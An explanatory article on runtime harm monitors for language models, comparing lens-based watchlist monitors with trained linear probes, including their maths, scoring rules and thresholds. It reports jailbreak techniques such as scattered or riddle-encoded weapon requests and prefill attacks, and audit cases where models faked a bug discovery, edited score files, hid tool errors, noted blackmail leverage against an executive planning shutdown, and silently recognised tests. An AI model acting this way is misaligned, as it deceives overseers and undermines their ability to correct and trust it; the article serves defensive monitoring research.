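# Zero-shot logit-lens concept flagging and trained probes as runtime harm monitors

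## What are a watchlist monitor and a trained probe?

A runtime harm monitor is software that checks a language model while it runs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of harm. Many monitors read the text of the user's request, the model's answer, or the model's written reasoning. Others read the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way from request to answer.

A watchlist monitor and a linear probe are two of the simplest monitors that read a model's activations. The watchlist monitor translates an activation into vocabulary words and raises an alarm if words from a prepared list, such as "bomb" or "poison", score highly. It is called "zero-shot" because it needs no labelled examples of harm. The linear probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations from harmful and harmless cases. Training fits a boundary between the two groups, and the probe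 classifies each new activation by which side of the boundary it falls on.

### From prompt to prediction

Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", a language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which some of this work began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into pieces. For example, GPT-2 splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive".

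The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. Each layer uses the current vectors to compute an update for each position, then adds it to the vector there. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between positions, so the vector at "has" can include information from "spins" and "webs". Another part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation that both monitors read.

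After the last layer, the model normalises (rescales) the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the prompt above, a good model should give "eight" a high probability. Computing the scores from the input tokens is called a forward pass. To write a longer answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a monitor gets new vectors for every token of the answer.

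### Two readings of the same vector

To answer the prompt about webs, the model needs the concept "spider", which the prompt never names. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows where that concept appears inside Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers. The explainer uses the logit lens, which takes the vector at an intermediate layer and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly, skipping the remaining layers. In the plot, the top tokens in the lower layers are fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

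A watchlist monitor meant to raise an alarm whenever the model was dealing with spiders would need a list of tokens ("spider", "spiders", perhaps "tarantula") and a rule for how high a listed token must score. With a suitable rule, it would fire on this prompt somewhere past layer 26. A text filter searching for "spider" would find nothing, because neither the prompt nor the expected answer contains the word. The same method could monitor for harm if the list covered a dangerous topic such as nerve agents.

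To train a probe for spiders, someone writes some prompts about spiders and some about other things, runs the model on all of them, and saves each prompt's vector at one layer and one token position (the readout position). They then fit a weight for each number in the vector to separate the two groups. The probe scores a new prompt by multiplying each number in its vector by the matching weight and adding up the results. It doesn't use the vocabulary, so it can in principle detect a category that no word names. It can also learn the wrong category, such as "prompts about animals", if the examples don't rule it out.

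Neither reading proves that the model uses the information the monitor detects. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, from Oliver's Notes, points out that a later part of the model can suppress a token that ranks highly at one layer. A probe's success shows only that a linear classifier can recover the information from the vector.

### Where the two methods came from

Both methods began as ways to study neural networks rather than to monitor them. The probe came first. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers, because they take readings at many points without affecting the model. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on a large set of photographs fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last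 block. The deeper layers convert information already in the pixels into a form that a linear classifier can use, without adding any new information.

They also found that, in a small network for reading handwritten digits, probes on layers with random, untrained weights cut the error from 8% to 2%. So a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned in training.

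The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist, who decoded GPT-2's intermediate vectors with the model's final matrix and found sensible guesses at the next word well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". As an explanation, nostalgebraist suggested that each layer adds a little to a running total, which tends to keep the vectors in the same coordinates from layer to layer, but also warned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

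Those coordinates do drift, though. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small fitted correction at each layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, instead multiplies the vector by a matrix that approximates what the later layers do to it on average. In the J-lens readout that *J-Space* gives for the prompt about webs, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the word appears in the logit lens readout. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* (2026), refines that matrix by mostly discarding the kinds of activation that give poor readouts. A watchlist can work with any of these lenses.

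### What a runtime monitor does, and what it looks for

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator can log the case for later review, pass it to a slower and more accurate checker, or cut the model off mid-answer. Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combines the last two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to block it. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Fewer than one escalation in a hundred ended in a refusal, so the probe could raise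 many false alarms without causing many refusals.

"Harm" can mean several things here, and a monitor built to catch one may miss another. The most obvious target is a harmful request. A monitor can look for that before the model starts writing, but users can disguise what they want. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered fragments of a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to put it back together. A harmful request also doesn't always lead to harm, because the model may refuse it.

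A monitor can instead target harmful output, which is closer to the damage but can be hard to judge by itself. In one example from the same paper, the user poses a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", with clues that identify the ingredients. The model replies with a recipe for hydrochloric acid in the language of a fairy tale. To address this problem, Anthropic judged each output together with the request that led to it. When paid testers attacked the older design, which checked requests and outputs separately, they found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Against the newer design they found 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate. The newer classifier was also larger and cost about 50% more to run, so the extra context may not account for all of the gain.

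The hardest target is a harmful intention that the model does not state. The request may be innocent and the output may look like competent work. In reward hacking, for example, a model earns a high score by cheating on a task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating. Goodfire also built probes that detect it in real time. Unstated intentions are hard to label. A person can read a request and say whether it is harmful, but whoever trains or tests a monitor for intentions has to infer them from behaviour.

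### Why developers want to read activations as well as text

A monitor that reads only a model's text can miss reasoning the model doesn't write down. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that the team expects text to become a poorer guide because capable models do more of their reasoning internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cited incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. The team now prioritises catching misaligned behaviour that the model does not put into words.

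Direct evidence shows that activations can contain information the text omits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It found cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. Recognising a test is not harmful in itself, but a model that does so silently could behave well only during tests, when its behaviour matters least.

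None of this establishes that a watchlist or a linear probe will catch what a text monitor misses. For probes, the best support comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared how different classifiers ranked the same attempted attacks. The probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of text classifiers did. The probe seems to detect something the text classifiers miss, at least for weapons-related requests to one family of models.

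### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Both monitors end in a number, and someone has to decide how high the number must be before the alarm sounds. That cut-off is the threshold. Suppose a monitor gives four harmful cases the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign cases the scores 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Two possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Harmful cases caught (recall) | Benign cases flagged (false-positive rate) | Alarms that are correct (precision) |
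| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Raising the threshold removes the false alarms but misses a harmful case. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one. Here the harmful case scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs of a harmful and a benign case, so the AUROC is 0.8. A monitor that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.0.

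A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. *CT0* (2026) reports results for a fast screener of incoming requests, which is neither a watchlist monitor nor a probe but has to meet the same standard. The screener had an AUROC of 0.966 on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign requests, all adversarially written. At a threshold of 0.3, it caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised those rates to 95.5% and 16.2%.

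At the 0.3 threshold, the screener raises about 1,778 correct alarms and 14 false ones, a precision of 99%. But harmful requests outnumber benign ones almost ten to one in that test, which is very different from ordinary traffic. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and the screener's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Out of a million requests, it would catch 889 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag about 67,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. The AUROC would be unchanged. With the same recall, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000 and raise the precision to 47%. In practice, the stricter threshold needed for that rate would also let more harmful requests through.

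## How does a watchlist monitor turn an activation into an alarm?

A watchlist monitor takes the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position and applies a lens, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It then reduces the scores of the watchlist tokens to one number. Most monitors repeat this at several layers and positions, then combine the results. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

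Only the word list refers to harm, but the choice of lens also matters because different lenses can give very different readouts of the same activation.

### The logit lens assumes that all layers share one set of coordinates

For an activation h, the logit lens computes

`softmax(W_U norm(h))`

Here norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix, so the lens treats h as if it had come from the last layer.

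The logit lens works only if a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at a middle layer as at the final one. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers and its vocabulary has two words. In the final activation, the first number is the score for "poison" and the second is the score for "bread". At a middle layer, the model stores the concept of poison in the second number, and later layers move it to the first. If the middle-layer activation is (0.2, 1), the logit lens gives "bread" the higher score, and a monitor with "poison" on its list misses the concept. To read the activation correctly, a lens would have to swap the two numbers first.

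Real models show a similar problem in their earlier layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100. On a prompt that required the model to work out "Mars" and then "red", the logit lens showed both words in the upper layers but produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The researchers still found the logit lens very useful in the layers where it works.

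### The tuned lens learns to predict the next token

The correction that the tuned lens adds at each layer is an affine map, made up of a matrix A and a constant vector b:

`softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))`

Training adjusts A and b until the lens's probabilities, q, are as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities, p, at the same position. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over every token v in the vocabulary and averaged over ordinary text:

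`KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )`

This is zero when the two distributions match. Nobody has to label anything, because the model's own predictions are the training target.

The same objective can hide the intermediate steps a monitor needs to detect. Suppose the model's final probabilities are 0.90 for "red", 0.05 for "Mars" and 0.05 for everything else. A lens that reveals the intermediate step might give "Mars" 0.60, "red" 0.30 and the rest 0.10. Its KL divergence is about 0.83 (using natural logarithms), while a lens that copies the final probabilities scores zero. Training therefore favours a lens that shows "red" as early as possible over one that shows "Mars".

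Gurnee and colleagues saw this happen on the prompt about Mars, where the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards and "Mars" appeared only lower in the ranking at some layers. They also built six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. In two of these sets, the next token was just a full stop or a line break, and the tuned lens recovered almost none of the hidden concepts. A harm monitor can face the same situation at the start of an answer, when the most likely next token may be "Sure" or "I" even if the request is about poison.

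In the earliest layers, the constant b accounted for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output. Since b is the same for every activation, the correction in those layers mostly reflected typical text rather than the activation itself.

### The Jacobian lens measures effects on later output

The J-lens replaces the trained map with a matrix of derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues asked how a small change to an activation would alter the model's final-layer vectors, both at the same position and at later ones. For layer ℓ, they define

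`J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ( ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t )`

`J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))`

In these formulas, t is the position of the activation and t′ is the position where its effect appears. The entry in row i and column j of J_ℓ measures how much number i in the final vector changes, on average, when number j at layer ℓ changes slightly. In the two-word model above, J would swap the two numbers, turning (0.2, 1) into (1, 0.2), so the lens would correctly give "poison" the higher score. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

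To estimate J, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 unlabeled passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling its training data. For each passage, they used backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a neural network, to measure how each number in the final vector changes with the activations at each layer. They averaged these derivatives over positions and passages to get one fixed matrix per layer. For Sonnet 4.5, they used the second-to-last layer's vector instead of the final one, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. More passages helped only modestly, and a J-lens fitted on just 10 already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at recovering hidden concepts.

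The derivatives from a single passage depend on how the model is using a concept there. Averaging them over many passages keeps the effects that are common across contexts, so the readout lists words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, not necessarily next. Through most of the network, the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens at predicting the model's next token. But it was better than both other lenses at finding hidden concepts on all six sets of prompts, with only a small lead over the logit lens on two of them.

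The J-lens makes two approximations. It multiplies the whole activation by derivatives, which describe the effect of small changes, and it uses the same average matrix in every context. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when this is justified. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would be exactly the slope of the best linear map from an activation to the average of the present and later final-layer vectors. Real activations are not Gaussian, and the layers in between are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors were larger in layers further from the output, which helps explain why J-lens readouts are poor in early layers.

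The same analysis suggests that the J-lens reduces the next-token problem without removing it. The average covers all later positions, but Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the effect, and many of those pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour. The readout therefore favours words the model is about to output, and a harmful plan for much later in an answer may produce only a weak signal.

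*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, by Blank and colleagues, describes the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that treats some nonlinear parts of the model as constants during backpropagation, so fewer errors build up between the output and the early layers. In one example, "basketball" appeared in the readout for "Jordan" at layer 4 with the R-lens, compared with layer 20 with the J-lens. The improvement grew with model size, and the smallest models showed none.

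### Five ways to score the same readout

Suppose a monitor for poisoning has the watchlist "poison", "toxic", "lethal" and "venom". It also has four control words, "water", "bread", "window" and "music", which should have nothing to do with harm. At one layer and position, the lens gives this invented readout:

| Rank | Token | Probability | List |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | chemistry | 0.200 | |
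| 2 | poison | 0.120 | watchlist |
| 3 | question | 0.100 | |
| 4 | safety | 0.080 | |
| 5 | the | 0.060 | |
| 6 | toxic | 0.050 | watchlist |
| 7 | water | 0.040 | control |
| 8 | recipe | 0.030 | |
| 9 | lethal | 0.020 | watchlist |
| 10 | answer | 0.015 | |

"Venom" is just outside the top ten, with a probability of 0.010. The three remaining control words have a combined probability of 0.010. The five rules score the readout as follows, using natural logarithms for probability mass:

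| Rule | Calculation | Score | What the rule ignores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any watchlist word in the top ten | At least one hit | Yes | Number of hits, their ranks and their probabilities |
| Plain count | "poison", "toxic", "lethal" | 3 | Ranks, probabilities and words outside the top ten |
| Rank-discounted count | 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂7 + 1/log₂10 | 1.29 | Probabilities and words outside the top ten |
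| Log-probability mass | log(0.12 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01) | −1.61 | Whether unrelated words score just as highly |
| Mass minus control mass | log 0.20 − log 0.05 | 1.39 | Changes that affect both lists equally |

One rule raises an alarm when **any watchlist word appears in the top k** tokens. It is the easiest rule to explain to someone reviewing an alarm, but a single stray word can trigger it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) recorded top-ten hits for six words, including "fake", "injection" and "fraud", to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read. But its reported score came from a classifier trained on features such as hits and ranks, using 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts, so this watchlist detector isn't zero-shot.

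A **plain count** of watchlist hits makes a single stray word matter less, but the score then depends on which forms of each word the list includes. "Poison", "poisons" and "Poison" may be separate tokens, so one concept can produce three hits. The score also depends on which languages the list covers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted words about falsity in the top ten J-lens tokens of Qwen3-8B. Its list had 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, because the lens decoded the model's activations into both languages.

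A **rank-discounted count** adds 1/log₂(rank + 1) for each hit, so a word in first place adds 1 and a word in hundredth place adds 0.15. If "poison" dropped from second to tenth place in the example and the words below it each moved up one, the plain count would still be 3, but the discounted count would fall from 1.29 to 0.99. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) calculated both kinds of count over the top 100 J-lens tokens. The discounted count depends less on exactly where the list of top tokens ends, since the last few places add little.

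They also kept words about refusal, risk and illegality separate from those about concrete harmful methods. In the example above, "safety" is not on the watchlist, but it might be good evidence that the model has recognised a dangerous request. Whether to include such words depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect the model's recognition of danger or the dangerous content itself.

**Log-probability mass** is the logarithm of the summed probabilities of all the listed words. It has no cut-off, so "venom" counts even though it missed the top ten. But a single very probable word can dominate the total, and the score also depends on the rest of the vocabulary. If the lens gave "chemistry" a much higher score, the total probability of the listed words would fall even if their own scores before the softmax stayed the same.

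**Mass minus control mass** subtracts the control words' log mass from the watchlist's. This is meant to remove changes unrelated to harm, such as a general shift towards common nouns. In the example, the watchlist has four times the probability of the control list, so the score is log 4, or 1.39. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) scored lists of words about evaluation with no correction, after subtracting control words, and after subtracting words about real-world deployment. The last version requires an opposite category, which is easier to find for "evaluation" than for "poison".

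Control words can also hide a real signal. Suppose "water" is a control word, which is reasonable for many kinds of request, and the user asks how to poison a reservoir. The probability of "water" rises from 0.04 to 0.15 while the watchlist words stay unchanged, so the control mass rises to 0.16 and the score drops from 1.39 to 0.22.

The choice of rule can change research findings as well as alarms. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, measured how visible a concept was in J-lens readouts of a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. On a percentile scale, ranks 1 and 25 differed by only 0.0001. A logarithmic scale and a comparison with control words of similar frequency both separated such ranks much better. The layer where the concept was most visible differed by about fifteen layers across the three measures.

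A monitor can also skip the ranking. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to translate words about doubt and certainty into directions in the residual stream, without needing labelled examples. They then subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions, which let them compare an activation directly with the result instead of calculating probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

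None of these rules accounts for how the words in a readout relate to each other. A readout containing "poison", "child" and "help" could come from a parent asking for first aid or from someone planning a murder. Gurnee and colleagues list this as a limitation of the J-lens itself, which produces an unordered collection of concepts.

### From many scores to one alarm

A model with 25 monitored layers produces 5,000 readouts when it writes a 200-token answer, and the monitor needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the plain counts at four layers are 0, 0, 3 and 1 for one activation, and 1, 1, 1 and 1 for another. Both have the same sum and average, but the maximum is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. A maximum can catch a strong, brief signal, while an average favours weaker signals that persist.

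Taking the maximum over many readouts also makes false alarms more likely. If one in a thousand harmless readouts contained a watchlist word by accident, and these accidents were independent, about 99% of harmless 200-token answers would contain at least one hit among their 5,000 readouts. Neighbouring layers and positions tend to give similar readouts, so the real figure would probably be lower, but an "any word, anywhere" rule can still flag many harmless answers even if it rarely flags any single readout.

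Researchers have handled this in different ways:

- Prosvirnin and colleagues summed counts over layers but used only the last position of the prompt, so their score is ready before the model starts to answer.
- Donnelly and colleagues averaged over layers 24 to 58 of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, a range in which J-lens readouts tend to be legible.
- *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* averaged over the whole response, which can dilute a signal that appears at only a few tokens.
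- In one of their experiments, Gurnee and colleagues took the median rank over layers and then the best rank at any position. This requires agreement among layers but allows the signal to be brief.

The last step is to set the threshold. A score of 1.39 means little by itself, because the scores of harmless requests vary with the model, the lens, the list and the combining rule. An operator can choose a threshold by running the finished monitor on a sample of harmless requests. If ten out of 10,000 score above 2.1, a threshold of 2.1 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% on that sample. Adding a word to the list can change all the scores, so the operator would then have to run the sample again.

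*J-Anchor* (2026) uses a similar calibration step in its defence against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer to steer it past a refusal. The defence uses the J-lens to build scores for refusal and harmfulness, and calibrates them against activations from benign requests.

### What appeared in Anthropic's alignment audits

Gurnee and colleagues found harm-related words in lens readouts when they applied the J-lens to transcripts from Anthropic's safety audits. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a real bug in a codebase, inserted a fake one and decided to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course. "Fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

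In another transcript, the model had to improve a system's performance but edited the file containing the scores instead. As it typed the false values, the readout included "manipulation". In a third, a tool returned a wrong value and the model quietly replaced it with the correct one. The readout included "hiding" as the model called the tool and "secret" right after the wrong value came back. A text filter would have had little evidence to flag in these cases, because these words were absent from the surrounding text.

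The researchers also tested Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant that learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails about the affair, the readout included "leverage" and "scandal". Just before its response, "leverage" appeared again, along with "threatening". Yet the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs across six versions of the test. An alarm triggered by "leverage" would have shown that the model had registered the opportunity for blackmail, but no harmful act would have followed.

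"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in that readout, apparently because the model recognised the situation as artificial. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such tokens from the model's activations. With them removed, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Removing the directions changed the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence of their role than the readout alone.

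A monitor with "fake" on its watchlist would treat three different cases alike, although only the first involved misconduct by the model. In the codebase, the word accompanied the model's own deception, while in the blackmail test it accompanied the model's recognition that it was being tested. In the third case, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, and "fake", "fraud" and "poison" appeared as the model read them. The model seemed to have correctly identified the auditor's deception.

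Two further experiments compared models deliberately trained to misbehave with models that lacked that training. The first used 40 ordinary coding prompts and a fixed list of words such as "trick", "fraud" and "secretly". At the start of the response, these words often appeared among the top ten J-lens tokens of a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, but almost never among the normal model's. The second experiment used a model trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it and conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 J-lens tokens even for unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never among the comparison model's. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions.

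These comparisons suggest that a watchlist could help screen a model for a hidden tendency. But an operator can't use it to identify which answers are harmful if the suspicious words appear even when the model is doing simple arithmetic.

The audit examples are case studies, and Gurnee and colleagues did not measure how many harmful transcripts a fixed watchlist would have caught or how many harmless ones it would have flagged. They also had the transcripts at hand when they interpreted the readouts. A watchlist would have caught "panic" only if someone had thought to include the word beforehand, and that choice is less obvious without knowing about the fabricated bug. Even the 28 tokens in the blackmail experiment came from readouts of the same six prompts that the researchers then used to test them.

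## How is a trained probe built, and how does it differ mathematically from a watchlist?

With a suitable scoring rule, a watchlist monitor computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, just as a linear probe does. The probe's weights come from labelled examples, while the watchlist's come from the model's vocabulary.

### Fitting a probe to labelled text

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI built probes to detect violence and harassment. They took 2,610 passages that experts had labelled and set aside a fifth for testing. They ran the passages through a version of GPT-4o and saved the residual-stream activations at several evenly spaced layers. To get one vector per passage, they used either the last token's activation or the maximum of each activation dimension over all tokens. They then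 fitted a logistic regression to the training vectors, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

Logistic regression converts an activation h into a probability of harm:

`p = σ(g·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))`

Here g is the list of weights, b is a constant, and g·h is the inner product, the sum of each weight times the matching number in h. Training adjusts g and b to reduce a loss, which is −log p for a harmful passage and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. Suppose h = (0.5, 2), g = (1, 0.5) and b = −1. The score g·h + b is 0.5, so p is 0.62. The loss is 0.47 if the passage is harmful and 0.97 if it is harmless, so a "harmless" label changes the weights more.

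An activation can have more numbers than there are training passages, so a probe can easily separate the passages using accidental differences between them. To limit this, Tillman and Mossing added a penalty for large weights, and found that a strong penalty worked best. They also trained a probe to detect wrong answers to factual questions, keeping all the answers to each question in either the training data or the test data so that the probe couldn't score well just by recognising a question.

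A simpler method sets g to the average of the harmful activations minus the average of the harmless ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared this with logistic regression on true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models. The two methods were about equally accurate, but changing activations along the difference of means had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true. Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can produce weights that point away from the direction representing truth, because this cancels out another feature that overlaps with it. This can improve accuracy on data similar to the training set, but it makes the weights a poorer guide to how the model represents the concept.

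The last step is to choose a threshold. A threshold of p = 0.5 is rarely suitable, because half the training examples may be harmful while almost no real traffic is. An operator can instead set the threshold using ordinary conversations, as with a watchlist. For their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

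### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ system scores every token of an answer, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one then gives a recipe for a nerve agent. The lesson's tokens are labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary logistic regression would push their scores towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

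Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training to deal with this and with stray high scores. At each position t, their probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and computes a score z_t, just as in logistic regression. The first change replaces this score with its average over the last 16 tokens:

`z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16`

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which is below a threshold of zero, whereas sixteen consecutive tokens scoring 2 would average 2 and cross it.

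The second change gives some positions more influence on the loss than others:

`loss = Σ w_t · L(y, z̄_t), where w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)`

L is the ordinary logistic regression loss, y is the label, and the sum in the denominator runs over all scored positions s. Suppose the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −2 and 4. The position scoring 4 gets 99.7% of the weight, with these results:

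| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

Training now barely penalizes the probe for giving the innocent opening of the harmful exchange a low score, but it penalizes a single confident false alarm in the harmless exchange nearly three times as heavily as before. This suits a system that may cut off an answer after one alarm.

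The researchers tested these changes with Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get information about weapons. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. Once trained, the probe uses a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

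### A watchlist as a linear classifier

The watchlist's weights follow from the formula for the lens. In many current models, the final normalisation divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, r, and multiplies each number by a fixed gain. If Γ is the matrix of gains, u_w is the row of the unembedding matrix for token w, and J is the Jacobian lens matrix, the token's score before the softmax is

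`score(w) = u_w · (Γ J h) / r = (Jᵀ Γᵀ u_w) · h / r`

The second step moves the two matrices to the other side of the inner product, which transposes them (ᵀ). *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) calls the vector Jᵀ Γᵀ u_w the token's representation. This vector, written d_w below, is a direction in the residual stream and is the same for every activation at that layer. The scale r is positive and the same for every token, so it doesn't change their ranking. For the logit lens, J is the identity matrix and drops out.

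Now take the average score of the watchlist tokens and subtract the average score of the control tokens:

`watchlist average − control average = g·h / r`

`g = (average d_w over the watchlist) − (average d_w over the controls)`

The watchlist score has the same form as a probe, but its weights come entirely from the word lists, the lens and the model. In the two-word model from the previous section, J swaps the two numbers in the activation, so the direction for "poison" is (0, 1) and the direction for "bread" is (1, 0). With "poison" on the watchlist and "bread" as the control, the weight vector g is (−1, 1). Ignoring the normalisation, the activation (0.2, 1) scores 0.8. The logit lens would reverse the weights and give −0.8.

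The match with a linear probe is exact when the threshold is zero, because dividing by a positive r can't change a score's sign. For any other threshold c, the monitor raises an alarm when g·h is greater than c times r, and r varies from one activation to the next. A developer can keep the cutoff for g·h fixed by leaving out the division. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To check whether a particular concept was present, they compared the activation directly with a single token's direction and called this a per-token probe.

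None of the five scoring rules in the previous section is exactly linear. Top-k rules and both kinds of count depend on how the watchlist tokens rank against the whole vocabulary, and log-probability mass depends on the whole vocabulary through the softmax.

Subtracting the control mass cancels that dependence. If each list has one word, the result is exactly the difference between the words' scores, but with longer lists, a word's influence depends on its current probability. In the earlier example, "poison" supplied 0.12 of the watchlist's total probability of 0.20, so it had 60% of the influence on the watchlist mass, while "venom" had 5%. An activation that decodes mainly to "venom" would give "venom" more influence than "poison", so no single set of weights describes the rule. This can help because a strong signal for one word can raise the alarm by itself, whereas a plain average would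 dilute it.

Taking the highest score over several positions also breaks linearity, for probes as well as watchlists. Anthropic's probe is linear at each position, but a system that acts on the first score above the threshold effectively uses the maximum.

The trained prompt-injection detector in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* combines a trained probe with a watchlist. Its last step is a logistic regression fitted separately for each model. But its inputs include the best rank of a listed concept, so the detector as a whole isn't linear in the activation.

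### What labels add

A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than an activation has numbers. A weighted sum of token directions could probably match almost any probe, given enough tokens and a free choice of positive and negative weights. A watchlist is much more limited because it contains relatively few words and usually gives them equal weight.

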